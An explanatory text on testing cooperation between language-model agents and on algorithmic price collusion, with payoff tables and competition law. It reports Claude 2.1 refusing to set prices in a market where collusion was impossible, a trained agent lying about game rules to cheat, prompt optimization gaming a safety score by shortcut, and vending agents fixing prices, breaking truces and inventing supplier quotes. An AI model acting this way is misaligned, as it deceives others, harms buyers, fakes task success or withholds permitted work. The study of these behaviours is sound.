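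## Testing cooperation mechanisms on language-model agents

The agents that learned to use contracts had each trained for one game. A language model can read the rules of a game it has never played, so researchers can test the same agent under several mechanisms and compare the results. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with four games and told every agent to maximise its own points.

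| Game | Choices | All cooperate | All defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players cooperate or defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. | 2 each | 1 each |
| Traveller's dilemma | Two players name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each gets that number. If not, the lower bidder gets its number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. | 5 each | 2 each |
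| Trust game | An investor who has already put $1 into a partner's business can add $4. The business quadruples the money, and the partner shares it equally or keeps it all. | 10 each | 4 each |
| Public goods game | Three players each keep 1 unit or pay it into a fund, which multiplies the money by 1.5 and splits it equally. | 1.5 each | 1 each |

If agents play only once, the only equilibrium in all four games is for everyone to defect. In the trust game, for example, the partner always gains by keeping the money, so an investor who foresees this invests nothing.

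Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. Every combination of agents played three times. Without a mechanism, all the agents except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Qwen and the Gemini version that didn't reason defected too, although earlier studies had linked selfish play to training in reasoning.

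The next table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved, where 0% is their payoff if everyone defects and 100% is their payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are converted from the published average payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods (three players) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 7% |
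| Repetition with the same partners | 77% | 89% | 36% | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, short record | 41% | 67% | 4% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, long record | 36% | 43% | 2% | 10% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 81% | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 78% | 71% | 88% | 80% |

In the trust game, once the investor adds the $4, the pair gets $20 in total whether or not the partner shares it. The percentages in that column therefore measure how often investors trusted their partners, not how often the partners deserved that trust.

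Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the theory doesn't explain why the results differ so much. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of them, so the agents still have to find the cooperative one.

### Playing the same partner again

Under repetition, the same agents play each other repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. For Ana and Ben's heat pump, the threat of requesting full heat forever after one defection was enough to sustain cooperation if the chance of another morning was at least one half. To see where that limit comes from, let δ, the *discount factor*, be the chance of another round. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect

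3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

and one that defects now can expect

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ. This simplifies to 4δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least 1/2. The threat is also credible, because an agent whose partner will defect forever does best by defecting too. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P). With the payoffs in CoopEval, the threshold is (3 − 2) ÷ (3 − 1), which is also 1/2.

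By the same reasoning, the chance of another round must be at least 1/4 to sustain cooperation in the traveller's dilemma, 1/2 in the public goods game and 5/8 in the trust game. An 80% chance is more than enough for all three, yet the agents did poorly in the traveller's dilemma, where cooperation should be easiest to sustain. One reason is that GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of that game and of the public goods game, before they had seen anyone else defect.

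In the prisoner's dilemma, changing δ, the probability of another round, to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference, which fits the theory because both values are above 1/2. But Tewolde and colleagues didn't test a value below 1/2, where cooperation should collapse, so the agents may have cooperated without considering that probability.

Repetition worked much less well in the three-player public goods game than in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, even though both require the same δ. In the public goods game, as with the homes on one grid, punishing a defector also hurts everyone else. But group size can't be the whole explanation, because repetition worked almost as badly in the traveller's dilemma, which has only two players. The largest group in CoopEval had three players, so the results don't show how these mechanisms would work for a street of 100 homes.

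### Playing with strangers

In the reputation experiments, partners changed at random every round, and each agent could see a record of what its new partner had done. A rule called *standing* can sustain cooperation in this setting. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it by defecting against someone in good standing. Agents cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest.

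To apply this rule, an agent must know whether its partner's past defections were justified, which depends on what the partner's earlier partners had done. The long record included this information, while the short one showed only the partner's own rounds. The agents did worse with the long record in all four games, although in theory it should have helped them.

Changing partners roughly halved the gain in the prisoner's dilemma, from 77% to 41% or 36%. The agents defected against known defectors 80% to 100% of the time, but they also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. With the short record, the gain fell from 54% at δ = 0.7 to 32% at δ = 0.9, even though a greater chance of future rounds should encourage cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly.

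The agents did much better in a Stag Hunt, in which nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. They averaged 4.96 points with the short record, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism. Reputation therefore seems to fail mainly when an agent can gain by cheating a stranger. This is discouraging for agents that buy and sell, since many of their trading partners will be strangers.

### Mediators and contracts

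A *mediator* is a program that can make decisions for the agents and publishes its plan in advance. For the heat pump, its plan could be to request moderate heat for both flats if both agents delegate to it, and full heat for any agent that delegates alone. If Ana's agent delegates, Ben gets 3 if his agent delegates too and at most 1 otherwise. If only Ben's agent delegates, the mediator requests full heat for him, which is his best choice anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse for Ben than deciding alone.

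A contract in CoopEval attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if everyone signs, much like the contracts for learning agents, but in CoopEval the language models had to write the terms. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, the agents voted on the proposals, and the winning proposal applied to the game.

Most proposals were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

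Weaker models had more trouble using a mediator than designing one. GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain under mediation, while Claude and the two Gemini versions achieved 85% to 87%. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. In a group of three, a mediator like the one for the heat pump cooperates only if all three agents delegate, so one agent that chooses at random can prevent it from cooperating. This may be why contracts did so much better than mediators in the public goods game.

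However, not every agent shared in the average gain. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from universal cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between the three repeats, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A person whose agent signed terms like these would have been better off without the mechanism, even though the group as a whole gained.

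Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a society in which people switch to agents that earn more. All six agents started with equal shares of the population, and the more successful ones spread over 1,000 steps. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the agents achieved at least 99% of the possible gain, while without a mechanism their share of it fell from 7% to 2%. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation. The result suggests that competition between agents can strengthen cooperation under the right rules. But the agents didn't change during the simulation, so they couldn't learn new ways to cheat.

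### Training each agent on its own reward

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied models that do learn from playing. They used three two-player games, each with several rounds:

- A prisoner's dilemma in which the prompt called the two actions A and B and never mentioned the game's name.
- A game of dividing hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values.
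- A new game called Trust-and-Split, in which the players divide ten coins. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines whether a coin is worth 10 or 1 to each player. Each sends one message, and then both claim coins at the same time.

If the claims in Trust-and-Split add up to more than ten coins, the players receive coins in proportion to their claims. When both claim all ten, each gets five, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other gets coins worth 100, and the average rises to 50. Each player has the winning hand equally often in the long run, so both would benefit from taking turns.

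Piche and colleagues first trained each agent with ordinary reinforcement learning on its own reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games, though some Qwen models improved at first. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands honestly but still claimed every coin.

Rewarding each agent for the sum of both players' payoffs produced excellent partners that were easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called *Advantage Alignment*, which takes into account that the other player is learning too. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the agent could have expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment instead uses

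own advantage now + β × (sum of own past advantages) × (other player's advantage now)

where recent rounds count for more in the sum, and β sets the strength of the second term. If the game has been going well for the agent, this term reinforces actions that help the other player. If it has been going badly, the sum is negative and the term reinforces actions that hurt the other player. The agent thus learns to reciprocate. LOLA, the method that Stastny and colleagues used, has a similar purpose, but its computing cost grows with the square of the model's size, which makes it impractical for language models.

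The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on a small Qwen model.

| What the agent trained on | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with Advantage Alignment scored an average of 2.96 per round when playing each other, compared with 1.0 when the researchers removed the second term. In the game with hats, books and balls, they scored an average of 109.8, about 86% of the maximum, compared with a score of 82.5 for agents that always claimed everything.

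Piche and colleagues also trained a small agent to play against a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, the small agent learned to cheat. It would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model, which used little reasoning, accepted this. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the small agent learned to cooperate because cheating no longer increased its reward.

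The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down. The agents also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated, scoring 44.9 to their 37.1 in Trust-and-Split. A bigger obstacle for agents that act for different people is that training requires information about both players' rewards, which two competing companies would have little reason to share. Once trained, the agents don't need this information.

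### When nobody can see the effort

Repetition and reputation depend on agents seeing what others did, and a contract that charges for an action depends on someone checking whether it was taken. The economist Bengt Holmström studied teams whose members' effort is hidden. Each member bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only a share of what it produces, so they may do too little even when more effort would benefit the team. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Holmström showed in 1982 that if the members divide exactly what the team produces, there is generally no way of dividing it that leads everyone to make the best effort for the team.

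*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned this into a game in which two agents each choose an option in their own case. In each case, one option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent that investigates loses 0.10 and the chance to earn 0.35 on its own task. It can then post an anonymous warning. Each agent gets 0.15 for choosing correctly and another 0.50 if both choose correctly. If agents always pass on what they learn and rely only on the warnings, the payoffs are as follows.

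| Payoffs (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 2: checks | Agent 2: does its own task |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: checks** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Agent 1: does its own task** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Both agents do best if both check, but checking is worthwhile only if the other agent is at least 90% likely to check too. If the payoff deducted for checking rises to between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

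At the original cost, GPT-5.6 Sol always checked, and both agents always chose correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 checked 90% of the time and succeeded in 78% of games. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in 22% and Anthropic's Fable 5 in none. Of 14 open-weight models, 11 succeeded in fewer than 2% of games, though some failed because they couldn't follow the required format. Sol checked less often as the cost rose, in 70% of cases at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40.

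Malenfant then isolated the incentive by using a scripted partner that always did its part. The agent received a share α of a team reward worth 1, and checking reduced its payoff by 0.35 plus the direct cost k. A selfish agent should therefore check only if α is at least 0.35 + k, which is 0.45 when k is 0.10. Sol, Opus and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched between not checking and checking very close to the predicted share, with average errors between 0.013 and 0.030.

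Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases in which checking lowered its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it often acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. A team would welcome such an agent, but a principal who had told it to maximise their own payoff might not. In the full game, it checked only 27% of the time.

These tests vary the reward for effort, but not who can see it. Another experiment shows why hidden effort is hard to manage even when results are visible. Malenfant automatically optimized the models' instructions for the game's overall score. Muse's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but its rate of checking fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the practice cases, the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one, so the optimized instructions were to choose the second most valuable. Success fell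 to 12.5% when Malenfant made the unsafe option unrelated to value, and to zero when the unsafe option was always the least valuable.

An operator who measured only success would not have noticed this until the pattern changed. Malenfant's method, CREDIT, tests instructions on sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no shortcut works for all of them. It gives credit for checking only if checking improves the result in every version. With instructions from CREDIT, Muse checked every time and always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe.

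### Points instead of principals

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the models the payoffs or the rules for calculating them. No agent had to find out what a person wanted, though doing so was the main weakness of the agents that swapped books for Anthropic's staff. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, the researchers tested cooperation and mostly assumed that control had succeeded.

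Tewolde and colleagues also told the agents to maximise their own points, which in a single round meant defecting. Few people would give a heating agent such a narrow order, with no thought for their neighbours. The results without a mechanism therefore show how models behave when told to consider only their own payoff, and they may be a poor guide to how the same models would act on ordinary requests.

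Except in the simulated society, no principal read a contract before the agent signed it, complained about a bad result or switched to another agent. A person who lost money because of an agent like Claude in the public goods game would probably step in, which could protect that person but also end the group's cooperation. CoopEval's software also carried out every contract and every mediator's plan, and the records of past behaviour contained no mistakes.

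Models' familiarity with famous games may also distort the results. Their training data probably includes a lot about the prisoner's dilemma, including the advice to cooperate first and retaliate when the other player defects. Tewolde and colleagues removed the names of the games and their actions, but in one published example Gemini recognised the prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs alone. They suggest that the models may do well in this game because it is simple or because it appears often in training data.

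Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Repetition worked twice as well in the prisoner's dilemma as in the traveller's dilemma, although the theory predicts the opposite. Piche and colleagues also found that simply prompting a model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in their two less familiar games. But those games are also more complicated, and repetition produced little cooperation in the public goods game, even though that game is famous.

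Recognising a game can also make a model less cooperative. In that published example, Gemini was playing a single round, so it followed the textbook analysis and defected. Familiarity might therefore inflate cooperation in repeated games and reduce it in single rounds. Researchers could test this by comparing a standard description of the game with an unfamiliar story, such as two heating agents sharing a pump, while keeping the payoffs and the number of choices the same.

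## Pricing agents whose cooperation harms buyers

The experiments with language models counted cooperation as a success whenever it raised the players' own payoffs. By that standard, two shops succeed when they stop undercutting each other, even though their customers pay higher prices.

Suppose buyers want 10 − p lamps a day at a price of p dollars, and each lamp costs $2 to supply. At a price of $2, buyers take eight lamps and the sellers just cover their costs. The buyer willing to pay the most would have paid almost $10, so the buyers' gains range from almost $8 down to almost nothing. They average $4 a lamp, or $32 in total. At $6, buyers take only four lamps and gain an average of $2 on each, while the sellers make a profit of $4 on each.

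| Price | Lamps sold | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| $5 | 5 | 12.5 | 15 | 27.5 |
| $6 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Raising the price from $2 to $6 costs the buyers $24. The sellers receive $16 of that, and nobody receives the other $8, because four people who would have paid more than a lamp costs the sellers go without one. Even the sellers' entire profit would not be enough to compensate the buyers.

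Now suppose Ana and Ben are the only two sellers, and each has an agent. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split equally between the two if the prices match.

| Profits (Ana, Ben) | Ben's agent: $6 | Ben's agent: $5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent: $6** | 8, 8 | 0, 15 |
| **Ana's agent: $5** | 15, 0 | 7.5, 7.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the agents can choose any price, they will undercut each other until the price is close to $2. Escaping the dilemma is a Pareto improvement only if we ignore the buyers, whom neither agent represents. Agents that hold the price at $6 would get a perfect score on Sourbut and colleagues' measure of collective capability. The contracts that protected a shared orchard would also work for a cartel, with a fine for every lamp sold below the agreed price.

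### How pricing programs learned to punish price cuts

Economists call it *collusion* when sellers keep prices high by rewarding each other for high prices and punishing price cuts. It is *tacit* if they do this without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would learn to collude tacitly. Two programs sold similar but not identical products, each of which cost 1 to supply. In a single round, selfish sellers would charge about 1.47 (the competitive price), while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

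The programs used *Q-learning*, which keeps a score for every possible action in every situation. Here the action was one of 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each program had 15 × 225 = 3,375 scores. After each period, it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the next situation)

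The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much the future counts. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest score.

The last term in the formula makes punishment possible. A price cut raises profit now, but the other program may tend to respond with a low price. If it does, the next situation has low scores, and these reduce the score of the price cut. A program can therefore learn to avoid undercutting without any information about its competitor's intentions.

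Calvano and colleagues measured the share of the possible extra profit that the programs captured, where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. Over a wide range of learning settings, the programs captured 70% to 90%. High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. So once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its price too, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54. In most cases, both programs were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

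When the researchers removed the programs' memory or made them give little weight to future profits, prices stayed near the competitive level. This is good evidence that the punishments had kept prices high. The captured share fell from 85% to 64% with three sellers and to 56% with four.

### Language models that avoid price wars

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two language models into the same market. In each of 300 periods, each model saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, then wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its user's long-run profit but did not mention collusion, and the models could not exchange messages.

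The researchers compared two prompts that differed by a few lines. One repeated that profit was the main goal and should not be undermined. The other encouraged experimentation and included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price with both prompts, but the prompt that stressed profit led to substantially higher prices and close to monopoly profits. That prompt lacked the reminder that lower prices sell more, but the models still gave that answer every time the researchers asked.

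In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the profit prompt with GPT-5.2.

| Sellers | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions undercutting | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt that stresses profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

A seller who wanted to avoid collusion would find it hard to word the prompt. Fish and colleagues took the prompt that mentions undercutting and added that early profits are better than later ones, which should make a rational seller less afraid of retaliation. The average price stayed the same, and the models mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often in their plans.

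To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The model's written reasoning therefore influenced its prices somewhat, though replacing the notes also erased everything else in them.

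The evidence of punishment is weaker than for Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs, which retaliated far more strongly. When one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was on average about 1 cent lower with the profit prompt and 0.2 cents lower with the other prompt. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion more broadly, as any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without being designed to. Buyers pay the same whether or not punishment sustains the high prices, but the distinction matters for predicting whether those prices would survive a determined competitor.

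Cooperation between bidders can also harm sellers. In repeated auctions between two bidders who valued an item equally, each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt mentioned the benefit of low bids. When the prompt was about winning more often, profit averaged 0.6%, and the auctioneer got nearly the full value.

### Price agreements between vending machines

Models that can send messages don't have to rely on prices as signals. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena version.

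Later models differed in how much they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier Claude models had, and that it also earned less. Its successor in these tests, Claude Fable 5, was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

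These agreements were often unstable. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it lowered its price to $2.14 to attract their customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. At one point, Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products.

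An agent's dishonesty towards its competitors can help buyers by breaking up a cartel. But a model that breaks its word to a cartel may deceive others too. Opus 5, for example, also invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers.

The simulation rewards only money, and Andon Labs has told models to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance. No real customer, regulator or court can respond to what the models do. The results show that current models can organise a cartel without help, but they don't show how often models would do so for a shop owner who had given more careful instructions.

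### How much of this would happen in a real market

The main objection to the early results was that the programs learned slowly. At one typical setting, Q-learning needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues replied that prices start to rise much earlier and that firms can train programs in simulations first. Such training carries over only partly: when the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the share of extra profit they captured fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Language models largely remove this objection, since Fish and colleagues' sellers reached high prices within 300 periods without any special training.

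The objection that the markets are unrealistic is harder to dismiss. The markets had few sellers, fixed costs and buyers who followed a simple formula. Calvano and colleagues relaxed these assumptions one at a time. The captured share fell only to between 70% and 80% when demand changed at random, but to below 60% when a competitor entered and left at random. They had not tested lasting changes in one seller's costs, which would make it hard to tell whether a price cut reflected lower costs or an attempt to steal customers.

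In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that these results are fragile. They point out that earlier studies mostly used identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms differ in their software, data and goals. They tested agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

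| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Larger and smaller versions of the model | 21% |
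| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The lamp market shows why more sellers should help buyers. If n sellers share the profit of 16 at a price of $6, each gets 16/n. A seller that undercuts slightly gets almost 16 once, and then nothing if a price war follows. Staying at $6 is worthwhile only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five. The result for three agents doesn't fit this pattern, and Keppo and colleagues found that three agents took longer than two to settle on a price.

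These findings suggest the danger is smaller, but they don't rule it out. Buyers still paid 7% to 10% too much in several of the mixed markets. A difference in model size didn't help them, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two sellers had different prompts. And sellers may not differ much in practice if most of them rent the same few models.

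Evidence from real markets is thinner and mostly concerns older software. Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, where pricing software raised margins only if all the local competitors used it. This fits the idea that the programs were responding to each other. Fish and colleagues cite another study, in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but these firms may differ from others in many ways.

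Buyers' own agents may also contribute to the harm. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of shopping agents based on language models. Customers were worse off, even though the platform and sellers had made no agreement.

### When pricing by software breaks the law

Competition law has traditionally been lenient towards tacit collusion, partly because people find it difficult to collude this way. Calvano and colleagues quote a review of laboratory experiments that found tacit collusion was frequent with two human sellers, rare with three and almost never seen with four or more, though some later experiments found more collusion.

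In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a violation requires an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in *Theatre Enterprises* (1954) that parallel behaviour alone is not an offence. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement. Two firms would therefore probably not violate section 1 if their separate programs both settled on $6 just by tracking each other's prices.

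When agents propose and accept a price floor of $2.15, their messages look like an ordinary price-fixing agreement. It is less clear whether a firm has agreed to something that its agent accepted without its knowledge. Prosecutors are unlikely to accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

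Competitors can also coordinate through a shared pricing tool without contacting each other. In August 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes software for setting rents. It alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors. In a proposed settlement in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when its software calculates rents, and to use such data to train its models only if it is at least a year old.

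Using the same pricing software does not by itself violate US antitrust law. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. The plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and they did not allege that the program passed confidential information between the hotels.

Some states go further. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing tools that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the tool's prices. It also makes cases easier to bring to court. New York passed a law in October 2025 against software that coordinates rents between landlords.

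Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids *concerted practices* as well as agreements. These are forms of contact, short of an agreement, through which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. Firms may still adapt to what they see their competitors do, so this rule too is hard to apply to purely tacit collusion between separate programs.

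The European rules can apply to firms that stay silent. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told agencies through the system that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice held that courts may presume that agencies that knew of the message colluded, unless they distanced themselves from it or gave other evidence to the contrary. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, much like an employee. They normally allow a firm to feed public data into its algorithm, but competitors that pool sensitive data in a shared tool may be colluding.

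### Protecting buyers without blocking useful cooperation

A ban on messages between competing agents would have prevented the vending machines' price agreements. It would have made no difference in Fish and colleagues' experiments, where the agents communicated only through prices. Such a ban would also stop agents from settling conflicts over shared software or arranging swaps. A ban only on discussing prices would avoid most of these problems, but two shops that share a delivery van would still have to tell each other what it costs.

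A related option is to restrict the data that pricing agents can use. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one seller saw less of its competitor's past prices. Limits on confidential data, like those in the RealPage settlement, do buyers little harm. Hiding public prices would be a mistake, because buyers need them to compare offers.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. An auditor could force a competitor's price down and see whether the program starts a price war and then returns to the high price. The test would have to use the firm's exact prompt and many repetitions, because small changes in wording affect prices and the models' outputs are partly random. Asking the model is not a reliable substitute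 for this test. GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude.

The drawback of such a test is that retaliation also keeps useful cooperation stable. Ana's and Ben's heating agents can keep to moderate heat because each retaliates when the other uses full heat, so an auditor who banned every program that retaliates would ban them too. Matching a competitor's price cut can also be ordinary competition. An audit therefore has to measure the effect on buyers as well as how the program responds.

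Sellers could also tell their agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction affected the behaviour of GPT-5-mini. But an overly cautious model may refuse legitimate work. In a test with only one seller, where collusion was impossible, Claude 2.1 stopped setting prices in two of three runs, and one of its explanations mentioned concerns about manipulating prices.

Market rules can make undercutting more profitable. Keppo and colleagues cite one proposal, *price-directed prominence*, in which an online platform gives cheaper sellers a more visible place. Suppose Ana's and Ben's lamps look different, so many buyers stay loyal to one or the other. At $6, Ana sells two lamps and earns $8. If she cuts her price to $5, she sells 2.5 and earns $7.50. But if the cut also moves her to the top of the ranking and raises her sales to four, she earns $12. The rule works against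 tacit collusion as well as explicit agreements, and nobody has to prove what the agents intended.

However, the same ranking also rewards a seller that abandons an agreement that benefits buyers. If all sellers agree to fit a safer plug that adds $1 to the cost of a lamp, a seller that leaves out the plug can undercut the others and take the top place. To prevent this, the platform would have to require the plug for listing or rank sellers by more than price.

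Keppo and colleagues also recommend keeping the algorithms in a market diverse, for example by checking whether a merger would give competitors the same pricing goals. In their study, language models and Q-learning programs failed to collude because neither could follow the other's signals. For a similar reason, separately trained agents in Stastny and colleagues' study failed to agree on a fair split, but that failure hurt the people the agents were supposed to help.

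Any of these measures therefore needs a way to exempt cooperation that is good for buyers. In European law, Article 101 allows an agreement between firms if it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and substantial competition remains. The safer plug might pass that test, but a $6 price floor with no other purpose would not.
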